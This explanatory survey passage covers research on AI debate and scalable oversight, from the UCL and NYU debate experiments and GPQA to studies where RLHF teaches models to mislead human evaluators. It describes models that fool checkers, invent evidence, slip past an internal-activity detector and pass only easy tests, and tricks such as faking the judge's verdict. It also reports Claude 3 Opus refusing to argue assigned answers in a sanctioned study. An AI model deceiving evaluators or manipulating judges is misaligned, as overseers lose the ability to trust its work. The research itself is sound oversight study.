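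According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company had given selected safety researchers access to Claude since 2022, before it sold the model commercially. Alignment researchers later applied by email, and Anthropic asked for their institution, links to their work and two or three sentences about their plans. Anthropic now gives free API credits for work on safety and alignment topics it considers high priority, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). OpenAI also subsidizes credits and is especially interested in researchers with little money or institutional support.

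These programs lower the cost of querying a model, but the company still chooses who gets credits and which versions of a model they can use. Khan and colleagues had trouble with debaters that gave up when assigned a wrong answer, which they blamed on RLHF training that rewards honesty. They thought models trained only to be helpful would argue better, but companies were not offering such models to outsiders.

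A personal connection also helped. On his MATS page, Dan Valentine recalls that Perez got the team access to more models and "lots of compute budget". A group with the same plan but no mentor at a company might have managed a smaller version of the study.

### Three rounds and sixteen drafts

Khan and colleagues took science fiction stories from QuALITY and kept only the questions that every careful reader, but fewer than half of the hurried readers, had answered correctly. As in the earlier experiments, each question had two options and only the debaters could read the story.

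Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, the two debaters wrote up to 150 words each at the same time, after reading the earlier rounds. A consultant had 300 words per round, so both kinds of transcript had the same 900-word limit. Software checked quotations against the story, as in Anthropic's experiment, ignoring punctuation and capital letters.

The researchers used best-of-N sampling to make a debater more persuasive. The debater writes N versions of its argument. A second model, which has not read the story either, estimates how likely it would be to side with the debater after reading each version. The highest-scoring version goes into the debate. Since the opponent is writing at the same time, the second model is given a fixed placeholder for the opponent's argument, which only asserts that the opponent is right.

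In one example, the question is what the narrator, Corrigan, thinks of Ildwar Gorb, a man posing as an alien to get a job. One draft quotes Corrigan objecting to "getting bilked" and dismissing Gorb with a curt goodbye. Another argues more generally that Corrigan never expresses admiration. The scores Khan and colleagues published correspond to probabilities of about 99.98 percent for the first draft and 95.4 percent for the second, so the first would be chosen over the second.

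This procedure doesn't change the debater's parameters or use the correct answers. It is a substitute for the reinforcement learning that Radhakrishnan had applied to Claude 2 and takes less compute. Both methods favor arguments that persuade the judge, but training can make a model much more persuasive because best-of-N can only pick from what the model already writes.

The team also needed to measure persuasiveness. It entered 20 debaters in a tournament, made from four language models with different amounts of selection or revision. Each played four opponents of similar standing, arguing both sides of 291 questions against each one. The researchers then fitted Elo ratings to the results, using the formula

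chance that debater 1 wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

where E₁ and E₂ are the two ratings. They set the basic version of Claude 2.1 at zero. Across the AI judges, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts per argument had a rating of 141, which corresponds to beating the basic Claude 2.1 about 69 percent of the time.

### What the judges got right

The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts as both debater and consultant.

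| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judge (GPT-4-Turbo) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | 89% (published estimate) | 92.5% |

With debate, human judges scored close to the published score of people who had read the story, although readers would probably score higher than that on these carefully filtered questions. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate closed about 60 percent of the gap between AI judges' scores with no help and their scores with the text.

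The human results came from 21 people hired through Pareto, a platform for recruiting annotators. Khan and colleagues started with 30 people and kept those who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations. They did not select people by the number of correct answers, because that would be impossible on questions without an answer key. In the final test, the judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. The researchers had also run seven smaller trials in the preceding weeks, with different prompts, models and word limits. Debate beat consultancy in every trial that included both, so its advantage is less likely to be due to a lucky choice of questions.

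In some debates the judge could question the debaters between rounds, and in others the judge read a finished transcript. Accuracy was the same in both formats, so the questions didn't help, at least with AI debaters and a fixed number of rounds. This helps interpret NYU's work, where Michael and colleagues let judges ask questions but made several other changes at once, which made the effect of the questions hard to isolate.

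The judges' confidence was also more useful than at NYU. In finished debates, judges were at least 75 percent sure of 65 percent of their verdicts, and 94 percent of those verdicts were correct. Human judges tended to be underconfident. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident and sometimes changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, and in a quarter of those reversals it was still more than 98 percent sure. AI judges also favored longer arguments. The researchers had to set strict word limits and run every AI judgment with the answers in both orders to keep these biases from distorting the results.

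### Why persuasion helped in debate and hurt in consultancy

AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The arithmetic of the two methods explains part of the difference.

A consultant argues for the right answer half the time. If R is how often it persuades the judge when it is right, and W is how often it does so when it is wrong, then

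judge accuracy in consultancy = (R + 1 − W) / 2

If R is 90 percent and W is 40 percent, the judge is right 75 percent of the time. If better arguments raise R to 95 percent and W to 60 percent, accuracy falls to 67.5 percent. If the consultant always won, the judge would be right 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing.

Khan and colleagues found that selecting among drafts helped consultants more when they argued for false answers. They suggested that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending false ones, which left more room to improve at the latter. Selection let a model find misleading arguments that it would rarely have produced on the first attempt.

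In a debate the judge has to reject one side, so persuasion on both sides can cancel out. The researchers gave each debater one rating for arguing for the correct answer and another for arguing for the wrong one. When copies of the same model debate, the Elo formula implies that the judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between these ratings. Equal ratings give 50 percent accuracy, and a 200-point advantage for the correct side gives 76 percent. More persuasion improves accuracy only if the correct side gains more from it, as it did in the tournament.

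The likely reason is that stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, and a debater with the correct answer usually has better ones to choose from. That debater can also quote a passage that its opponent left out. A judge facing a lone consultant has to guess that such a passage exists and get the consultant to reveal it. When Valentine and the others reviewed the human judges' 161 mistakes, they found that the judge had failed to do this in 74 percent of the failed consultancies. In 67 percent of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly. NYU's reviewers had seen much the same pattern with student debaters.

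An experiment in the paper's appendix complicates the word "persuasive", though. Khan and colleagues gave an AI judge only the debaters' arguments, only their quotations, or both. Arguments alone produced the least accurate verdicts. Quotations alone produced the most accurate ones, and adding arguments to them helped the wrong side. Similarly, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that human judges did no better with arguments than with excerpts alone. Much of debate's benefit on QuALITY may therefore come from having two opposed parties search the story for evidence, and less from their arguments. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they make the exchange more natural and realistic.

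Other findings also call for caution about the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. The choice of language model affected a debater's rating more than selecting among drafts did, so the most persuasive debaters were also generally more capable. Selecting among a single model's drafts still improved accuracy, but GPT-4-Turbo gained nothing further from more than 16 drafts. The link was also weaker when the model that picked the drafts was different from the judge. Human judges were less accurate with two low-rated debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, which supports the main finding. But they were about equally accurate with each of those two, whose ratings differed by 139 points, so people and AI judges evidently find different things persuasive.

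### One reading task and a general title

Some readers objected, fairly, that the title states a general law when the experiment covers one reading test. "Leads to" suggests that more persuasive debaters produce more truthful answers in any setting, and the title doesn't mention that the result depended on hidden stories and checked quotations. The abstract that Khan and colleagues submitted to the conference did not name the test, QuALITY, either. A revised abstract names it and adds that the judges are as capable as the debaters except that they don't have the text, but the title stayed the same.

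The objection matters more because the team had tried other tasks and failed. In an appendix, Khan and colleagues report debates between copies of GPT-4 on ten standard tests, with GPT-4 as the judge. On every test except TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, the judge did worse than a single model that answered the question with a good prompt. They also tried a weaker judge, Claude 2, which is closer to the situation that scalable oversight is meant for. Claude 2 did no better on MMLU with GPT-4's debates than without them. The researchers informally tried GPQA, the graduate-level science test from NYU, and found that the debaters didn't know enough to build a persuasive case.

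Khan and colleagues suspected that the models of the time were too weak as judges or debaters, and recommended trying again with better ones. That may be right, but the negative results fit what Kenton and colleagues found later in 2024, when debate clearly beat an unaided AI judge only on tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. The paper supports only the claim that debate helps when one side has documents the other can't see and software can confirm what the documents contain, which is narrower than the claim in its title.

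The paper acknowledges most of this in its discussion. Its experts, like NYU's, had more information than the judges but did not reason better. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could have invented an alternative story that the judge could not check. The stories were also short compared with the published literature that a debate about a scientific question might draw on, and a model may know things that it can't trace to a source. Finally, RLHF had inclined the debaters toward honesty, so the experiment doesn't show how well debate would work with models that had learned to deceive.

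### What came from NYU, and where the lead authors went

Khan's team used a good deal of NYU's published work. The stories, questions and wrong answers came from QuALITY. Michael and colleagues supplied the consultancy comparison and the basic arrangement of informed experts and an uninformed judge. Khan's team fixed the length of debates at three rounds partly because Michael and colleagues had reported that human judges often stopped a debate too early. Khan and colleagues also used 569 examples from NYU's human debates to train GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge. Training it to predict the correct answer improved its accuracy, but training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it less accurate.

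Conversations with NYU researchers also played a part. Khan's team thanks Julian Michael and David Rein for technical insights and discussions, and Bowman was an author of both papers. The dates suggest that these contacts saved time. Khan's team began its first experiment with human judges, comparing debate with consultancy, on November 9, 2023, and NYU's paper appeared in the middle of that month. Someone on the team must have known the design before it was public. A group without these contacts could have started from the published paper a little later, with the same dataset and comparison.

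Khan and colleagues published their code and prompts, including those for the debaters, judges and consultants. Because they mainly used APIs, another group could repeat most of the study without Anthropic's permission, as long as the companies kept the same models available. Outside groups would need Anthropic's permission to repeat the experiment that involved training Claude 2.

The three lead authors have since joined Anthropic. Hughes started as a contractor, working on ways of getting around models' safeguards among other topics, and is now a researcher there. Valentine is on the technical staff and works partly on scalable oversight. MATS's *Akbir Khan* page describes Khan as a member of Anthropic's technical staff and still a doctoral candidate at UCL, with scalable oversight among his interests. MATS says fellows in Anthropic's stream often go on to safety research at Anthropic,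 Redwood Research or OpenAI. The debate project's code is still public, but outsiders' access to the lead authors' future work now depends largely on what Anthropic lets them publish.

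## NYU's experiments without a company's training system

Anthropic's 2023 experiment did not settle whether training debaters to win makes judges more accurate, and nobody outside the company could retrain Claude 2 to find out. In 2023 and 2024, NYU researchers relied on open-weight models, access to commercial ones, and hired experts, all of which a university could get. They trained their own debaters, tried debates about computer code but abandoned them, and wrote GPQA, a science test that AI companies soon adopted to measure their models.

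### Training Llama to debate

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael ran the training experiment and reported it in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Arnesen had been a software engineer at Amazon and a runner-up at the World Universities Debating Championship. The team chose open-weight models and public code because they hoped to support oversight research outside the major AI companies.

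Llama 2 and Mixtral, the first models the NYU researchers tried, were poor debaters. They rambled, often ran out of space before reaching their main argument, and opened with high-school debate formalities such as "Good morning, judge". Training on about a hundred transcripts of NYU's student debates made them briefer, more combative and better at using quotations, though they also picked up the students' slang.

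Finding a judge was harder. Open-weight models made too many mistakes, so the team used GPT-4-Turbo, but simple tricks could fool it. A debater with the wrong answer could restate the question and its own answer at the start and end of its speech, or finish with an imitation of the judge's verdict that named the debater the winner. Each trick raised the judge's error rate by ten percentage points. GPT-4-Turbo also agreed with a lone consultant 72 percent of the time, although consultants were right only half the time.

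OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered a way around this, because it lets customers train a copy of a model without having its parameters. Arnesen and colleagues trained GPT-4-Turbo to predict the verdicts and confidence of human judges in 1,611 debates and consultancies from the NYU and UCL experiments. About a tenth of those verdicts were wrong, but in an early trial, a judge trained on human verdicts had more realistic confidence than one trained on the correct answers, probably because an answer key contains no information about how sure a person should be. Both tricks also stopped working in that trial.

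The debaters in the final experiment were copies of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which another company, GradientAI, had adapted to read long texts. They first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches, about a fifth from NYU's students and the rest from Khan and colleagues' best GPT-4-Turbo debaters. They then practiced by debating against themselves.

Each practice debate had two rounds, and in each round both sides wrote at the same time. The debater in training wrote two versions of its opening speech and, for each of these, two versions of its second speech, which produced four complete debates. A second speech's score was the judge's confidence at the end of its debate, and an opening speech's score was the average over the two debates that began with it. The procedure gave three pairs of competing speeches for each side of a question, or 7,512 pairs for 1,252 questions.

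The training method was a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the better of two texts. Ordinary DPO uses only the information that one text is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by setting a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first speech:

target = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(c₁ − c₂)))

Here c₁ and c₂ are the scores of the two speeches. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of about 80 percent, while 0.61 and 0.60 give about 52 percent, so a trivial difference hardly changes the model. As in Anthropic's experiment, the debaters' reward did not depend on the truth. Unlike Anthropic's judge, this one stayed fixed while the debaters trained and was never trained on their speeches.

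### Four points, and where they came from

The fully trained debater won 82.5 percent of its debates against the version that had only imitated other debaters. On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate when it read debates between fully trained debaters (p < 10⁻⁶). Radhakrishnan had looked for this link between debater skill and judge accuracy at Anthropic but had not clearly found it. The gain appeared even on the harder questions, where the imitation-only model would have chosen to defend the wrong answer. Training consultants the same way made them more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

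Arnesen and colleagues also tested debate against stronger forms of consultancy. In the original form, the judge hears one side, so debate might win just because the judge hears both. They therefore added two versions in which consultants argued for both answers without seeing each other's speeches. These are the judge's average scores over all stages of training:

| Method | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
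|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides' cases together | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides' cases, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Judges' accuracy differed by nine points between single consultancy and debate, and seven of those points came from hearing both sides. Replies added two points at most, and judges were just as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttals affected the judge's decisions, whereas Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work because an opponent would point out flaws that the judge would miss. Arnesen and colleagues' result agrees with the UCL team's finding that quotations helped an AI judge more than arguments did.

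Having an opponent may matter more during training. The fully trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as the version trained only by imitation. Consultants appeared to quote less as training went on, and by the end 98 percent of the quotations in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The team also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge. GPT-4o and the original judge ranked the debaters almost identically (a correlation of 0.98) but agreed much less about the consultants (0.51). Consultants seem to have learned what worked on one particular judge, and debaters something more generally persuasive.

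The experiment is a weak test of scalable oversight because the judge was a much stronger model than the debaters, whose only advantage was having the story. It also measured the judge's accuracy, not the trained model's. In the 2024 talk, Michael said that the real goal was to train models to give more accurate answers themselves, and that researchers had not yet worked out how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that improves the model. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a model's answers.

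NYU's team lacked a large model that it could train. To save memory, it trained a small set of added parameters instead of all of Llama's, and it thought that larger models and more computing could produce much more persuasive debaters. It also relied on OpenAI for the judge, using API credits the company provided. Anyone repeating the experiment exactly would need OpenAI to keep offering the same model for fine-tuning. The debaters are easier to reproduce because Arnesen and colleagues published their code and described the training data, settings and failed alternatives. Their stronger forms of consultancy are useful even to researchers who never train a model, because if debate beats only single consultancy, the advantage may come from hearing two sides.

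### Debates about code, with judges who couldn't program

In QuALITY debates, the debaters know more than the judge only because they can read the story. In 2024 a group that included Bowman, Michael, Shi Feng and Akbir Khan tried instead to create a gap in understanding, by asking people who had never programmed to judge debates about code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* explains what they did and why they stopped.

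The judge saw a short computer function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. The functions came from two published sets of programming problems, HumanEval and the harder APPS. GPT-4 invented a plausible wrong output for each. The judge could search the web and question the AI debaters or, in a consultancy, the single consultant. Five people who had judged debates for Khan's UCL team took part in two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies.

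One function counted the sentences that begin with "I" in the input "Hello world". The output is 0, but a GPT-4-Turbo consultant had to argue for 1. When the judge pressed it for a reason, it claimed that the function had an "abstract" logic under which the text metaphorically met the condition. The judge recognized this as an evasion. In another session, a debater admitted that its assigned answer was implausible and could not recover.

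| Pilot | Questions | Model | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | HumanEval | GPT-4-Turbo | 8 of 10 correct | 10 of 10 correct |
| Second | APPS | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 correct | 9 of 10 correct |

Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same function, which outputs 222. It looks like a program that converts 8 to base 3, but it subtracts 3 at each step instead of dividing by 3. A real conversion would give 22. A judge who had never read code would have to learn the difference from the debaters.

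With ten sessions in each cell, the differences between debate and consultancy mean very little. The main problem was that consultancy scored so high. The experiment was supposed to imitate an AI system that could exploit a person's ignorance, so a dishonest consultant should have fooled the judge often, but it almost never did. In the second pilot, judges gave the right answer an average probability of 87.5 percent when the consultant was lying and only 66 percent when it was telling the truth. NYU's 2023 judges had also done better with a dishonest GPT-4 than with an honest one.

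The models argued badly for wrong answers because their developers had trained them to be honest and helpful. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if the instructions contained any hint that it should mislead the judge. After the researchers removed those hints, it still often refused or changed sides partway through on easy questions, where it was usually sure of the right answer. It was more willing to defend wrong answers to harder questions, because it was less sure of the right ones. But then the debater with the right answer made mistakes too, and the judge could learn little from either debater. The researchers also gave each model a step-by-step record of the program running, with a false version for the dishonest side, but this improved the arguments only slightly.

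Judges also made little use of the web, averaging between 0.8 and 2.3 searches per session. Some searched for a single variable name, not realizing that the programmer had made it up and it wasn't part of Python. Searching matters because a skillful liar could invent a consistent but false account of how Python works, and a judge would need outside evidence to expose it. One reader of the postmortem suggested that judges ask both debaters what to search for.

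A company might have had better models to work with, including ones trained only to be helpful, which Khan's UCL team had also lacked. It can also train a model with human feedback on a large scale. The postmortem mentions Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters as a possible substitute. When a reader suggested directly switching off an open-weight model's refusals so that it would be willing to lie, the reply was that the model would also have to learn to debate well.

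Publishing the failure helps other researchers. Khan and colleagues had met the same reluctance to defend wrong answers on QuALITY, so researchers now have warnings about commercial models from two different tasks. They can also copy the inexpensive check of running a few consultancies to see whether a dishonest consultant fools anyone before paying for a full study. The postmortem argues that the pilots are not evidence against debate, because the models never created the danger that debate is meant to address. If the group had reported only its scores, readers might have concluded that debate makes judges worse. The postmortem also lists what the group had not tried, including fine-tuning GPT-4 and deliberately training a model to mislead. The group offered its code only on request.

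### GPQA as a test for oversight

NYU's third project, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark (GPQA), needed no trained model. Rein and seven co-authors, including Michael and Bowman, released it in November 2023. Rein had been an early employee at Cohere, where he helped train language models.

The group wanted to replace QuALITY. Many of the test's stories are on the web, so a judge has to work without internet access, which is not how anyone would supervise an important AI system. Bowman wanted questions that a smart, careful person could spend hours on, with every ordinary resource, and still need the debaters' help to answer.

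People with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry wrote the questions, each with four possible answers. Other experts in the same field tried them, to check that someone with the right training could reach the intended answer. Skilled people from other fields then tried them with unrestricted access to the web. A physicist, for example, might spend half an hour reading chemistry papers and still choose the wrong answer.

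According to Bowman, the questions that worked best combined difficult concepts with knowledge that practitioners have but rarely write down. One example appears on the *GPQA Diamond* page of Vals AI, a benchmarking company. Two chemists are leaving a laboratory, and one complains that "my compounds are on top of each other". A chemist would understand that the speaker had failed to separate the compounds by chromatography, in which compounds of similar polarity travel about the same distance. Someone else might have trouble learning this by searching for the phrase.

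*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts scored 65 percent on the full set of 448 GPQA questions, or 74 percent after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. Non-experts spent more than 30 minutes on average and scored 34 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The difference between the two groups makes GPQA suitable for sandwiching.

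But experts disagree with the answer key on a quarter or more of the questions, so a judge whom the key marks wrong may sometimes be right. The benchmark's Diamond subset reduces this risk. It contains 198 questions that both expert checkers, but at most one of three non-experts, answered correctly.

The debates had to wait for more capable models. GPT-4 with a search tool scored 39 percent on GPQA when the benchmark came out, and a debater that doesn't know the answer can't explain it. Bowman said that no language model at the time was good enough, so companies had nothing here that the university lacked. Google DeepMind's researchers included GPQA in their 2024 debate experiments, with a weaker model as the judge, but according to Michael they did not get positive results on it.

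### GPQA as a measure of company models

A university group had designed GPQA for supervising AI, but companies found a more immediate use for its hard questions and reliable answer key in reporting their models' progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made GPQA Diamond one of the first two tests on its public benchmarking site. It later compared developers' own GPQA scores with its measurements for models released between 2023 and 2025. Five American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek and Alibaba) had published scores, all within three points of Epoch AI's results.

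Scores then rose quickly. On Vals AI's version of the test, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scored 92 percent, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) scored 95 percent. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because so many score near the top. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) credits GPQA with "remarkable staying power" but describes it as clearly saturated. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about seven wrong answers out of 198. One question is worth half a point, so small differences between leading models mean little.

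Artificial Analysis lists an expert score of 65 percent next to models' results on the Diamond subset, but experts got that score on the full set. The experts who checked the Diamond questions got all of them right, because the researchers selected only questions those experts had answered correctly. Neither number measures how well a new group of experts would do on the subset.

Models can now answer almost all of GPQA's questions, which makes it less useful for comparing the best models but removes the obstacle that delayed its original use. Unaided experts are still no better at questions outside their fields than they were in 2023, so researchers could run the debates that Bowman wanted, with human judges from other fields and a fairly trustworthy answer key. They would still need to find a model that argues well for wrong answers, which was also a problem in the code debates. They would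 also have to limit what judges could do online, since chatbots can now answer the questions.

GPQA gave companies a well-checked measure of scientific ability that they did not have to write themselves. It helped debate research less, at least in its first year, because models improved too late for NYU's initial round of experiments.

### Where the researchers went

Rein moved to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, and led the work on HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses to compare models with people. He explained the change of approach in *47* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Researchers make tests such as GPQA harder by choosing questions that fewer people can answer, but a model may answer those and still fail at a long, ordinary job. METR instead estimates how long each task would take a suitably skilled person and finds the task length at which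 a model succeeds half the time. Like GPQA, HCAST depends on paying qualified people to attempt the tasks.

Michael had been a research scientist at the NYU Center for Data Science. By April 2025 he headed the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Julian Michael* (2025) page. He now works on AI safety, evaluation and alignment at Meta. He still lists debate among his main interests and describes GPQA as part of his work on scalable oversight. Arnesen is a research engineer in the NYU group, according to his website.

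The group continues, and according to NYU, Microsoft's 2026 gift came with a place in a network of universities that help test AI systems for safety and security problems. Some of the group's oversight work has continued through new partnerships. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (Yoav, Juan V and colleagues, 2025) came from a MATS project that Michael mentored, and was published with its code. Shi Feng, who worked on the code debates, and Michael also co-wrote *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), which moved debate from science fiction stories to claims on which people already hold strong views.

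## Two papers written jointly by university and Anthropic researchers

Jiaxin Wen is the first author of two papers that university and Anthropic researchers wrote together. The first, from 2024, is about how training with human feedback can make a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch. The second, from 2025, proposes a way to train a model without human labels. The team trained only open-weight models for the first paper, but the second depends partly on models and data that Anthropic has not released. This difference is hard to tell from the author lists, which share several people and universities.

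### Training that makes mistakes harder to catch

In RLHF, researchers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings and then use it to score another model's answers. If the raters overlook certain errors, the reward model probably won't penalize them, and the other model can raise its score without getting better at the task.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained this way would also mislead real people. For the reading task, they had a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters choose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argue for its choice. They first trained the model to imitate 531 examples from NYU's 2023 debate study, then trained it further with one of two reward models. One predicted the verdicts of judges in Khan and colleagues' debate experiments. The other predicted which of two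 chatbot answers visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public comparison website, would prefer.

In the programming task, an open-weight model from DeepSeek wrote Python solutions to problems from APPS, the set that NYU also used for its code debates. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs in a pilot study. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest of the tests that come with each problem (34 on average).

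Thirty-five evaluators hired through Upwork, a freelancing website, had three minutes to check each answer against the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and both earned more for correct judgments.

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
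|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Debate judges' verdicts | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Across all questions, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF than on the earlier ones, so they were not putting in less effort.

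One programming problem concerns a cinema clerk who starts with no money and sells 25-ruble tickets to a line of people holding 25-, 50- and 100-ruble bills. The program must work out whether the clerk can give everyone change. Before RLHF, the model's solution contained a line that would crash on some inputs, and the evaluator easily spotted it. After RLHF, its solution was still wrong, but it had no such line and passed all five tests the evaluator wrote. In the reading task, the model learned to invent more convincing evidence and stop contradicting itself halfway through an argument.

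Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers instead of a stand-in for human judgment. Those models became more accurate and misled people much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the effect.

The danger for oversight is that training can make a model's answers look more correct than they are. A developer who measured only human approval would have concluded that these models were improving. Checking a few answers by hand might not help, because the developer could be misled by the same arguments. The researchers also adapted an Anthropic method that looks for signs of bad behavior in a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead through RLHF.

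### A problem with the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the claim that this happens under ordinary RLHF. They reviewed the code and found what they considered major bugs. During training, the software cut each story to about its first 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000. In a check with GPT-4o, the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer almost nine in ten questions. The reward models received none of the story. As a result, the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and its reward couldn't penalize invented quotations.

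Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model that could read it, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from about 50 percent to more than 70 percent, and it no longer fell as the model gained reward. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy still did not fall as its reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

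The authors replied that they had meant the reward to be flawed. They argued that a person in a hurry can't read a long story to check every answer, so a reward model without the story is a realistic stand-in. That is a reasonable defense of the reward model, although the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments, who also lacked the story, at least had software that verified quotations. It is a weaker defense of hiding most of the story from the model that answered the questions. The authors pointed out that popular training software often shortens texts, but a company that wanted correct answers would have good reason to fix this.

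Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, so the finding that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models still stands. However, the reading experiment is now poor evidence about normal RLHF. The programming result is more reliable. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues doubted that this explained most of the effect. Still, rewarding programs for passing the two easiest tests strongly encourages programs that pass only easy tests, and a company with a larger budget could use a stricter reward.

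The critics could find these problems because the code was public. Repairing the experiment was harder, because each run took eight high-end GPUs about three days and the team often waited days for its turn on a university's machines. This is partly why they corrected only one of the three experiments.

### Searching for labels that fit together

If human ratings can misdirect training, researchers might try to train models without them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained models on labels the models had produced themselves. They started with pretrained models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Such a model may already have learned a good deal about what makes a mathematical solution correct, even if its answers do not reliably reflect this.

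The method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that fit together. Suppose the task is to mark proposed solutions to school mathematics problems as true or false, and one problem asks how many pencils are in each of ten boxes. ICM gives any set of labels a score:

score = α × (sum of log p over all examples) − (number of contradictions)

p is the probability the model assigns to an example's label given all the other labeled examples, and α sets how much this predictability counts. A label with a probability of 90 percent adds about −0.1 to the sum, while one with a probability of 50 percent adds about −0.7. The score is therefore highest when the labels follow a pattern that lets the model predict each one from the others.

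If predictability were the only criterion, marking every example true would satisfy it, because the model would quickly pick up the pattern and predict each label with near certainty. Counting contradictions discourages this. If one solution puts five pencils in each box and another puts six, they can't both be true. In tasks that compare two answers, A can't be better than B while B is better than A.

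Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. The program gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and resolves any contradictions among them.
2. It picks another example, favoring those with a logical connection to examples that already have labels. It can also return to an old example, which lets it correct early mistakes.
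3. The model reads the other labeled examples and gives this one the label it finds most likely.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, the program tries every consistent combination for the two and chooses the one with the best score.
5. The program keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, the program may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely with larger drops and as the search goes on.

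With the settings in the paper, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 percent chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2 percent chance at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search avoid getting stuck with a mediocre set of labels. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the final labels.

The fourth step matters when most of the existing labels are wrong. A correct new label would contradict them and might be thrown out, so the program first checks whether changing the old labels would give a better fit. When Wen and colleagues started a search with only wrong labels, accuracy fell moderately.

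### Results against human labels

On mathematics problems, Llama models trained with ICM did about as well as models trained on the answer key. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, ICM matched training on the answer key with a 70-billion-parameter Llama but fell somewhat short of it with an 8-billion-parameter one. On Alpaca, a collection of paired chatbot answers, ICM beat training on labels from human annotators.

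Wen and colleagues suspected that these results were too good to be true, so they copied the data into a new file without the answers and ran the method again. One co-author also reproduced the findings on a Claude model with separately written code. To check whether any equally accurate labels would have worked, they tried labels with randomly placed errors. These gave worse results, perhaps because ICM's mistakes are consistent with the model's understanding of the task.

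The researchers also tested ICM on a task at which models clearly outperform people. The model had to guess which of two blog posts from an existing academic dataset was written by a man. Five human annotators were right 60 percent of the time on the test questions, while the model trained with ICM was right 80 percent of the time, the same as a model trained on the true labels. Training on human labels could not bring out this ability because those labels were little better than guesses. The same problem would arise with any question that a model can answer better than its supervisors.

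*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains in theory why such a method could work. It treats the pretrained model as a starting guess about the world and favors answers that are jointly likely under that guess, which makes it harder to fit a model to accidents in a small set of labels. The paper relates debate to the same principle. A jointly likely set of answers can still be wrong if the model learned something false from its training text.

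### The test on Claude

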